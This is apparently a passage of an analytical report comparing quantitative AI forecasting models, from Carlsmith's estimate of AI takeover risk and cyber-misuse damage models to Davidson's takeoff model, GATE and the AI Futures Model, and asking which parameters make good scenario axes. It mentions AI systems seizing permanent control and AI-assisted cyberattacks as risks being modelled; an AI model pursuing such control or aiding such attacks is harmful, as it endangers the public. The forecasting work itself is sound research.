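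A scenario axis for how well people respond once AI systems start causing serious harm would separate Carlsmith's view from the superforecasters' much better than an axis for whether alignment is easy or hard. The superforecasters expect alignment to be harder than Carlsmith does and still see less danger, so scenarios built around the difficulty of alignment would miss most of the disagreement between them.

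The final premise deserves more attention than its last place in the tornado chart suggests. The chart used an illustrative range of 0.85 to 0.99. Lowering the bottom of that range to the superforecasters' 0.40 increases the premise's swing from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, level with feasibility. Carlsmith considers this premise largely a matter of ethics, since it concerns how bad it would be for AI systems to take permanent control. More evidence about AI might not settle it, so scenario writers could leave readers to judge the outcome for themselves.

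The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. The medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median overall estimate, so this gap is weaker evidence of bias than the survey's tenfold gap. But Kokotajlo's overall estimate, 65%, was also higher than the product of his six answers, 44%.

Question wording also affects the estimates. The superforecasters said 6% when asked about the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat after seeing their work, mainly because he did not find their written arguments very persuasive.

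### Models of cyber misuse

Recent work on misuse of AI applies the same multiplication to events with a track record. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each one, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

- the number of attackers
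- the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of getting through each step of an attack. The team took the steps, such as gaining initial access to a network, from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. They used crime statistics and case studies to estimate a baseline without useful AI. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale.

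In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems at the time increased the expected damage. The expected damage was much higher still for AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. Leading AI systems have become far better at hacking since then, so the higher estimate is probably more relevant now.

Murray and colleagues found that no single factor was key to the increase. AI helped attackers make more attempts in some scenarios and better ones in others, and it did not consistently favour skilled or unskilled attackers. Because the effect depends on the kind of attack, a scenario writer can't take one general axis from these models, such as whether AI mainly adds attackers or makes each attack more effective.

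This finding is about what causes the increase in damage, which differs from what causes the uncertainty about it. If everyone agreed that AI would triple the number of attackers, that factor would explain much of the increase but none of the disagreement. The experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of the probabilities of success. The estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks, so they are least certain for the most capable AI.

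Part of the difference between quantities and probabilities is mathematical. As with Carlsmith's premises, an input's rank in a product depends on its squared coefficient of variation. For a probability with mean *m*, this is at most (1 − *m*) / *m*, because a probability can't exceed 1. A quantity has no such limit. If an analyst knows nothing about a probability of success and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its squared coefficient of variation is 0.33. If the same analyst is 80% sure of the number of attackers to within a factor of three either way, and the logarithm of that number follows a bell curve, its squared coefficient of variation is about 1.1. The number of attackers then ranks well above the probability of success, even though the analyst knows nothing about that probability.

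The ranking could also depend on whether people or language models supply the estimates. The language models gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of the increases in quantities were often much smaller, and their estimates were less uncertain overall. Ranges taken from the models might therefore make the number of attackers look less important than ranges taken from people would. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and the same caution applies to any ranking of factors calculated from those numbers.

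## What the compute-centric takeoff models show

Unlike the multi-premise models, the Full Takeoff Model produces dates and durations. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents its results. The model is compute-centric because it assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. AGI here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

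### Distance and speed

Davidson divides takeoff into the distance AI has to cover and its speed. The distance depends on two inputs. The first is the training requirement, which is the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's central estimate is 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), while the largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The second is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do only 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10,000, or four factors of ten, but he considers anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible.

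There is little evidence about the size of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests it spans five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two orders of magnitude.

The two inputs also constrain each other. The model adds half a gap for the climb from 1% of tasks to 20%, and Davidson judged that existing AI could not yet do 1%, so one and a half gaps had to fit between the largest existing run and AGI. With a requirement of 10<sup>36</sup>, the gap can be at most about 7.5 factors of ten. By the same reasoning, a requirement of 10<sup>31</sup> limits the gap to about 4.3, just above Davidson's best guess for it.

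The speed is the growth rate of the effective compute in the largest training run, *E*:

*E* = *S* × *H* × *M*

*S* is software quality, *H* is FLOP per dollar, and *M* is the money spent on the run. Because *E* is the product of the three, its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

Davidson estimates that if AI did none of the research itself, *E* would first grow by about 0.7 factors of ten a year, while developers put a rising share of the world's chips into one run. Once that share stopped rising, growth would fall to about 0.4 factors of ten a year. A gap of four factors of ten would then take around 8 years to cross. A gap of two would take 2 to 3 years, because the faster early growth would cover much of it. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by about two thirds.

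### Automated research and diminishing returns

The full model replaces these fixed growth rates with a loop that it repeats at every time step:

1. It calculates *E* and looks up what share of tasks AI can do at that level.
2. It adds the AI's work to that of humans in software research, hardware research and the wider economy.
3. It calculates how much this research improves *S* and *H*, and how much economic growth adds to *M*.
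4. It starts again with the new, higher *E*.

Research has diminishing returns. If the yearly research input *I* grows at a steady rate, software grows at the rate

g(*S*) = λ × *r* × g(*I*)

The returns, *r*, are the number of times software or hardware doubles when the total effective research on it to date doubles. Davidson uses about 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware. The parallelisation penalty, λ, reflects duplicated effort. With λ at 2/3, roughly Davidson's best guess, twice as many researchers do only 1.6 times as much useful work. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, *r* falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at the physical limit.

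The effect of automation depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything else up. The model uses a standard economic formula in which output is

*Y* = (average of *y*<sup>ρ</sup> over all tasks)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *y* is the amount of work done on a task. The substitution parameter, ρ, is negative, so plenty of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks and humans move to the rest. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *x*) times as much human work, and if AI increases the work on its own tasks by the same factor, output rises by that factor too. If AI work then becomes unlimited, its tasks drop out of the average, and the total increase in output is a factor of 1/(1 − *x*)<sup>1 − 1/ρ</sup>. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of the tasks then multiplies output by between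 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64. The real model gives lower figures because it includes tasks that only machines, or computing power for experiments, can do.

With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks lasts about 5 years, compared with about 12 if AI does no research or other work. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of 4.5 in a scenario with short timelines, but only 1.7 in one with conservative parameter values.

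### The Monte Carlo simulations

For the 10,000 Monte Carlo runs, Davidson gave each parameter a conservative value (slower takeoff), a best guess and an aggressive value (faster takeoff). Every draw fell between the conservative and aggressive values, with half on each side of the best guess. The simulation redrew most parameters if they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 factors of ten.

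A second simulation changed only the distribution of the training requirement, lowering its median from about 10<sup>36</sup> to about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. The table shows when AI could automate all cognitive tasks, and how long takeoff lasts in the runs that reach this point by 2100.

| Percentile | Date, original | Date, lower requirement | Takeoff, original | Takeoff, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
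| 10th | 2029 | 2027 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 50th | 2043 | 2033 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 2070 | 2044 | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054 | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Lowering the training requirement brings the 10th percentile date forward by less than three years, the median by almost ten, and the 80th percentile by 26. The requirement therefore matters much more for scenarios with late AGI than for those with early AGI. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives a slightly different median date (2045) and median takeoff length (3.6 years), but these differences are small compared with the effect of the requirement.

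The simulation also correlated the inputs. If one kind of AI investment grew quickly, the others tended to as well, and a high training requirement tended to come with a large gap. Davidson suspects these correlations are too strong and make the extreme results more extreme. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a takeoff of 0.4 years in a scenario with aggressive values and 27 years in one with conservative values, close to the simulation's 1st and 99th percentiles of 0.3 and 28 years.

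### The parameter importance analysis

The parameter ranking that Epoch AI calls superficial comes from varying one parameter at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. The table below lists the seven most important parameters for takeoff speed, in Davidson's order. The last column gives values that Davidson discusses, which are not always the ends of the range used in the analysis.

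| Rank | Parameter | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | Best guess 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Best guess 4 factors of ten, range 1 to 8 |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty, λ | Best guess about 2/3 |
| 4 | Software returns, *r* | Best guess 1.25 |
| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than the wider economy | AI might do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of all tasks |
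| 6 | How much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research, ρ | Best guess −0.5 |
| 7 | How far longer thinking time can replace training | 1 to 3 factors of ten, possibly more |

The difficulty of AGI and the size of the gap are hard to vary separately, because an easy AGI rules out a large gap. A scenario writer would probably choose these two as axes, and one of the four resulting combinations, "easy AGI, large gap", might then be a scenario that the model does not allow.

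λ's third-place ranking is also doubtful. Davidson estimates *r* from past progress, so a lower λ implies a higher *r*, and their effects cancel out in the long run. A lower λ still lengthens the delay before extra research produces results. Changing λ while holding *r* fixed makes the model inconsistent with past data and may exaggerate λ's importance.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft warns that results from varying one parameter at a time could mislead if the default values are unrepresentative. The reviewer asks for each parameter's effect averaged over the values of the others, the interactions between pairs of parameters, and each parameter's correlation with the results across the Monte Carlo runs. Calculating the correlations would need no new runs.

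The reviewer also thinks that the gap is probably the most important input and that Davidson may underestimate it. Some of the evidence, such as brain size, gives only a lower bound, and the highest of several lower bounds is a better estimate than their average. I find this convincing, and a larger gap would make slow takeoffs more likely.

Davidson adjusts the model's forecast for factors it leaves out. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also makes takeoffs somewhat longer in general, because companies need time to develop and deploy AI. The ranking can't include the jump or the delays because they aren't in the model.

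### What moves the arrival date

Davidson's list covers only takeoff speed, but the report also gives several effects on the arrival date. The first row of the table uses the Monte Carlo medians and the other rows use best-guess scenarios, so only the rough sizes of the effects are comparable.

| Change to the model | Full automation arrives earlier by |
|---|---|
| Lowering the median training requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 10 years |
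| Including the work that AI does before AGI | 6 years |
| Letting longer thinking time replace some training | 5 years |
| Doubling software every 1 to 2 years instead of every 2.5 | 2 to 5 years |
| Letting spending on training runs grow faster than in an earlier forecast | 2 years |

The training requirement has the largest effect on both takeoff speed and the date of AGI. Thinking time ranks last of the seven parameters for takeoff speed but has a large effect on the date. With the training requirement fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but makes AGI arrive earlier, so a gap labelled "aggressive" in Davidson's analysis is conservative for the date. The reviewer recommends a warning about this wherever readers might compare the two outputs.

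### What later data changed

With thinking time included, full automation arrives around 2040 in the best-guess scenario. Kannegieter, another reviewer, offered five arguments for later dates, but data since then has moved the estimate earlier. The AI Futures Project says updated inputs give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A 2025 update changed two inputs. First, it raised the growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, because developers were using at least four times as much computation each year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. Second, it assumed that the systems of late 2024, trained with about 10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. If going from 1% to 100% takes a million times as much effective compute, as in Davidson's best guess, full automation then needs about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>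 FLOP instead of 10<sup>36</sup>.

| Inputs updated | Date of full automation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | |
| Growth of effective compute | Late 2034 | 5 years |
| Training requirement | 2032 | 8 years |
| Both | Late 2028 | 11 years |

The combined change is smaller than the sum of the two because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. These results are for a central scenario, and the average over several scenarios was 2030.

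The training requirement, which moved the date most, was also first in Davidson's ranking. The ranking matched the sources of growth less well. Roughly half of the increase in growth came from better algorithms, which relate to software returns, the fourth-ranked parameter. If software efficiency triples every year and research effort grows as fast as Davidson assumed, software returns are about 5 instead of 1.25, although effort has probably also grown faster than that. The other half came from larger training runs, and none of the top seven parameters covers spending on them.

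That is partly because the ranking was for takeoff speed, and could reasonably leave out an input that mainly affects the date. The two updates moved the date by 11 years, but shortened the time between society recognizing AI's potential and full automation only from 4 years to 2 or 3. But current growth rates are also easy to treat as known facts and give no range, and here the estimates were far off.

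The new requirement depends little on the share of research that AI could do in 2024. Assuming 1% instead of 2.5% raises it only to about 5 × 10<sup>32</sup>. The requirement depends much more on the six factors of ten, which come from the same thin evidence as before. Anyone using the model now should start by re-estimating what current AI can automate.

### GATE and the choice to invest

In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets how fast investment grows before and after society recognizes AI's potential. *GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, instead calculates the investment that an imaginary planner who can foresee the results would choose to give people the most consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less. Its three modules convert investment into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automation into economic output, part of which goes back into AI.

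GATE's main outputs are economic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that yearly growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, which the paper defines as more than 30% a year, requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected the unautomated tasks to hold growth back more.

The strength of that bottleneck depends on ρ, which GATE sets to −0.65 by default. With that value, in the simple formula from the Full Takeoff Model, unlimited AI work on half of the tasks raises output at most 5.8-fold. With ρ at −2, the limit is 2.8-fold. Potlogea and Ho found that large accelerations typically still occurred with much stricter bottlenecks.

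They also added three forces that could slow growth:

- AI developers invest less because they capture only part of the value of their research.
- Investors are unsure whether AI can ever automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks.

In the simple formula, the third force lowers the limit on output by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*) if nobody moves, so at 50% automation the limit halves from 5.8-fold to 2.9-fold. With all three forces active, GATE still produces explosive growth near full automation. At 40% automation, the economy grows by 12% a year.

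Potlogea and Ho compared too few settings for a full ranking, but enough to show the separate effects of two forces. In the default run, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of the world's yearly output. Adding developers' failure to capture the full value of their research hardly changes this. Adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15%, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho are not sure why the gap is so large, and suggest that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. I would be cautious about using GATE to rank anything related to investment until someone explains the gap.

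A reviewer whose comments Epoch AI published thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. For example, an AI that first assists experienced workers may later replace them, but GATE keeps the relationship between people and AI constant. Trying several fixed values of ρ, as Potlogea and Ho did, does not test for this fragility. The reviewer also says taxes, subsidies and other differences between private and social returns could greatly affect timelines, and recommends studying them.

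Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the program sometimes fails to find the best investment path, which makes the results unreliable for some parameter values. In a sensitivity analysis, such an error would make a parameter look influential. The documentation suggests changing the settings slightly and checking whether the results jump.

### After AI research is fully automated

GATE can't represent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software very quickly without much more hardware or economic growth. Davidson and Tom Houlden model this case in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model starts when AI can do all AI research and has three main parameters:

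- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves than it did in 2020–2024. The estimates range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to software research, *r*, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, which Davidson and Houlden consider about 60% likely.
- The distance to the limits of software is how much more efficient AI could become. For AI trained with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, they estimate about four factors of ten before it learns as efficiently as a human, with further gains possible beyond that.

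A simplified version shows how the first two compare. Suppose software doubled once a year before the explosion. An eightfold speed-up then makes the first doubling take 1.5 months. Each doubling doubles the research AI does per month, but the next doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research, so it takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long. Each doubling therefore takes 11% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and 2.8 times as long if *r* is 0.4.

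| Output | At the medians | Speed-up from 2 to 32 | Returns from 0.4 to 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for ten doublings | 9 months | 38 months to 2.4 months | 2,200 years to 3.8 months |
| Doublings in the first year | 18 | 2 to the software limit | 3 to the software limit |

Varying the returns changes the time to ten doublings far more than varying the speed-up does, but only because low returns almost stop progress. (In reality, growing hardware would prevent a wait of 2,200 years.) The speed-up has more effect on how short that time can be. The two matter about equally for progress in the first year, and at their high ends only the limit of software stops the explosion. The 18 doublings at the medians equal 5.4 orders of magnitude, so the limit could matter there too if AI can't become much more efficient than human learning.

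An earlier paper, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, examines two obstacles that the simplified version leaves out. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments AI can run, and training each new system can take months. Davidson and Houlden adjust their estimate of *r* for the first obstacle, so their range for *r* already includes a judgement about how much the limit on computing power slows research.

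The returns to software research, *r*, have nearly the same central value in this model (1.2) as in the Full Takeoff Model (1.25). They rank fourth in the Full Takeoff Model because takeoff there ends at full automation, and most of it happens while humans still do part of the research. This model starts at full automation, so its parameters don't include the training requirement or the gap, which rank first and second in the Full Takeoff Model. Progress in this model accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, which makes *r* a natural axis for scenarios about what happens after AGI.

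## What the AI Futures Model shows

The training requirement ranked first in the Full Takeoff Model, although the evidence for it came mostly from comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, sets its equivalent parameter by extrapolating the time horizon of AI on coding tasks. The AI Futures Project argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence than brain comparisons for how much effective compute advanced AI needs.

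### Three stages of automation

The model follows one leading AI company through three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the company's coding until it reaches the automated coder milestone. In the second, AI improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher. The AI Futures Project calls such a system a superhuman AI researcher, and at that point the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself. It becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and may then reach superintelligence, which the project defines as being twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

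The same equations run through all three stages. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarised them in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the post that announced the model. Research effort *R* is the product of research taste *Q* and the rate of experiments *X*:

*R* = *Q* × *X*

Software efficiency *S* then improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *S*<sup>1 − β</sup> × *R*

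Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding ability and research taste, and these in turn speed up further software progress.

Two bottlenecks limit how much automated coding helps. The first is the coding that AI can't do yet. The model combines coding tasks with the same kind of formula as the Full Takeoff Model and sets ρ to −2. In the simple version, that caps the gain from automating half of the tasks at 2.8-fold, and a parallelisation penalty reduces the cap to roughly its square root, 1.7. The second is the computing power that experiments need, because of which even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only a finite factor. The forecasters' 90% interval for that factor is 2 to 201.

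The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of research taste picks experiments 3.7 times as valuable as a median researcher's. In the model, AI replaces each human whose taste is worse than its own. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first, while AI displaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

### From the time horizon to the automated coder

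The time horizon has only one job in the model, which is to set the effective compute that an automated coder needs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much effective compute the leading company had at each date, and match it to the time horizons of the systems released then.
2. Extend this relationship until the horizon reaches the length required for an automated coder. The effective compute at that point is the target.
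3. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve reaches 100% at the target, and its shape has to fit estimates of how much AI speeds up coders today.
4. Run the equations forward, with AI doing its share of the coding, until effective compute reaches the target.

The horizon trend therefore determines how far AI has to go, and the rest of the model determines how fast it gets there.

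The required horizon in step 2 is very uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Lifland's estimate was around 130 years of human work. Kwa thought experiments and research taste would replace coding as the bottleneck long before AI reached even a three-year horizon. He also found it unclear what a three-year horizon means, since a person doing a three-year project gets feedback from a manager along the way.

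The measurements also have problems. Kokotajlo notes that the people who set the human times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set them for shorter tasks. Because of how METR fits its curve, an AI's measured horizon can also get shorter when the AI improves at some group of tasks. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on easy-to-check software tasks at about 20 times the figure on METR's tasks. That is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months.

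### Which parameters move the date and the takeoff

The developers ran what one of them calls a basic sensitivity analysis and made the five most influential parameters the main sliders on the model's website. These five cover both the date of the automated coder and the speed of takeoff, but Kwa's notes on the analysis treat the two outputs separately. Only the first entry in each column is clearly ranked, and the rest follow the order of the notes.

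| Time until the automated coder | Time from the automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder | How quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows |
| Present doubling time of the horizon | How far AI must go beyond the best human researcher to match top experts in every field |
| Horizon required for an automated coder | Growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 |
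| | How much better the best researchers' taste is than the median |
| | How much research slows with a tenth of the computing power for experiments |
| | How fast research would go with unlimited coding labour |
| | Research taste of the first automated coder |

The two columns share no parameters. Choosing both scenario axes from the left-hand column would produce scenarios that differ in when coding is automated but hardly differ in what happens afterward, except for the effects of takeoff starting earlier or later.

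Kwa lists the lower six entries on the right because each could extend the time to superintelligence beyond 6.5 years. They could therefore explain a slow takeoff, but some may have little effect on whether a fast takeoff lasts three months or a year.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

The parameter that most affects the date is what the AI Futures Project calls the "doubling difficulty growth factor". It is the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten, needed for one doubling of the time horizon, divided by the growth needed for the previous doubling. At 1, every doubling needs the same growth, so the horizon grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. At 0.9, each doubling needs 10% less growth than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

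The main argument for a value below 1 is that AI may eventually outperform humans at coding tasks of any length. No finite horizon would describe such an AI, and an exponential trend never reaches an infinite one.

Recent data doesn't settle the matter. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, as expected if the value were below 1. Kokotajlo leans towards a different explanation, because other benchmarks sped up too, including ones that wouldn't be expected to curve upwards. Companies also began to scale up reinforcement learning in 2024, and they can't keep expanding it at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits this explanation fairly well. Three of the four measures it examined, including METR's horizon, had sped up, and two straight lines predicted unseen data better than a single curve. A new training method would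 change the slope abruptly, whereas doublings that keep getting easier would bend the trend continuously.

Kwa reports in METR's note on a simpler model that this one parameter can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A small calculation shows why its effect is so large, and why it depends on the other settings. Suppose the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes 5 months, and effective compute grows at a steady rate. If each doubling takes *q* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take

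5 × (1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *q*) months

At 2,000 working hours per year, a horizon of one work-year is 11 doublings away and a horizon of 125 work-years is 18 doublings away.

| Growth factor *q* | Months to a horizon of 1 year | Months to a horizon of 125 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34 | 42 | 8 |
| 1 | 55 | 90 | 35 |
| 1.1 | 93 | 228 | 135 |

When *q* is 0.8, raising the horizon an automated coder needs from 1 year to 125 years adds only two months, because the last seven doublings happen that quickly. When *q* is 1, the same change adds almost three years. The effect of *q* also depends on the required horizon. Moving *q* from 0.9 to 1 adds 21 months if the requirement is 1 year and 48 months if it is 125 years.

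The full model behaves in the same way. When Kokotajlo set the growth factor to 1 and left his other settings unchanged, the model's date for an automated coder was 2034, five years later than his baseline, and he later quoted 2035. When he also shortened the present doubling time to about 4 months, the date was 2030. Another user of the website set the factor to 1 and got 2042. A tornado-chart bar that runs from 2028 to 2049 for one baseline could therefore be much shorter for another.

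Kokotajlo is also unsure whether he should keep the other settings fixed. If the horizon grows exponentially forever, a horizon of a given length can't mean what he normally takes it to mean, and the length required for an automated coder has to change too. So a one-at-a-time run that changes only the growth factor may combine values that no forecaster would believe at once.

Kwa doesn't endorse a model this sensitive to the time horizon, and suspects that the horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the growth factor. Existing evidence on coding speed-ups may already count against the latest dates. The model's median estimate is that AI made coding 1.6 times as fast at the start of 2026. If that is right and corresponds to automating 37.5% of the work (since 1/1.6 = 0.625), and the share was at most 20% a year earlier, then the logarithm of the odds rose by at least 0.88 over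 that year. On an S-shaped curve it keeps rising at the same pace, so the share reaches 99% by the end of 2031. This estimate is rough and assumes that effective compute keeps growing as fast as it has, but 2049 is far later.

### How fast takeoff goes

Once AI does all the research, the model's fastest takeoffs come from a loop in which better research taste produces better AI, which has better taste. The AI Futures Project asks whether this loop would speed up by itself, without more computing power or gains from coding.

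Let *m* be the number of times AI's research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The loop then follows the same rule as Davidson and Houlden's software intelligence explosion, with *m*/β in the place of their *r*, so each doubling of taste takes

2<sup>β/*m* − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. If *m* is larger than β, this is less than 1 and progress accelerates. The project calls that case a taste-only singularity.

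With Lifland's median values from December 2025, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But *m* is uncertain enough that doublings speed up in 38% of his simulations. In 17% of the simulations, each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the one before. A takeoff can still be fairly quick without the singularity, because the company's computing power keeps growing and automated coding helps a little. In Lifland's median simulation, superintelligence arrives 5 years after an automated coder.

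According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest reason Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland is that he uses a higher taste slope, the rate at which AI's research taste improves. The forecasters have since revised their values. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published in August, reports that Lifland raised both of the inputs that determine *m* because of a forthcoming test of research taste. These inputs are the taste slope and how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median. Since *m* is proportional to the slope and to the logarithm of the second input, we can calculate what each forecaster's medians imply. The table keeps β at Lifland's December value throughout to isolate the disagreement about taste.

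| Medians | Taste slope | Best researchers compared with the median | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 11% shorter |

The point at which progress starts to accelerate lies between Lifland's values and the other two forecasters'. So people who work on the same model and see the same evidence disagree about whether takeoff would sustain itself or need more hardware. That makes the taste slope a better candidate for an axis than its numerical range suggests.

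However, the formula for taste is a guess beyond the human range. In the formula, each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor. Kwa points out that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would then have ideas about 50 times as good, and says he has no idea whether that is right. A survey by the project, with only 12 responses, found that the pattern roughly holds between median and top human researchers.

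### Early automation and fast takeoff

Short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to occur together in the simulations. Among Lifland's runs in which AI reaches superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have doublings that each take less than 70% as long as the one before. That is twice the share among all runs.

Part of this comes from the equations, because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after coding is fully automated. The date when takeoff starts also affects how long it lasts. A user noticed that raising the growth factor for the time horizon from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than 4, although that parameter belongs to the first stage. One of the developers traced this mostly to computing power, which grows more slowly by the time a late takeoff begins.

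But part of the correlation is an assumption, because the forecasters specified that if AI improves quickly at coding, it tends to improve quickly at research taste too. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early automation and fast takeoff go together. He argues that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power, and the first AI to cross the threshold will probably use it inefficiently, which leaves a lot of room for rapid improvement. The model will likely make "late and fast" look rare, but a scenario writer whose axes are date and speed should probably keep it anyway.

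### What the updates of 2026 changed

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier in each of its three updates in 2026. In April, the project lowered its estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time, previously 5.5 months, by at least a month. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years, and he also lowered that to one year. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

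The August update made the forecast depend less on the leading parameter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed disagreement over the growth factor among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, and also doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to set the target. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift.

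The threshold for an automated coder is much clearer when measured in uplift than in time horizon. The full model implies an uplift of 32 instead of Kokotajlo's 20, but at his doubling time the difference adds only 3.5 months. In the table of horizon doublings above, requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of 1 year adds 35 months on an exponential trend. However, nobody measures uplift well. Staff surveys probably exaggerate it, and METR's own study attracted too few of the developers who benefit most.

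All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he guessed the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the inputs had come from different people. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have steered towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen results from a simplified uplift model before he chose his own values.

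The next table shows their dates for the automated coder after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

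Lifland's interval shrank from about 58 years to 43. Some of that may be because the question changed. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which the forecasters had not consistently assumed before. The early half of his distribution narrowed more clearly, with the gap between his 10th percentile and median falling from 5 years to 2.6.

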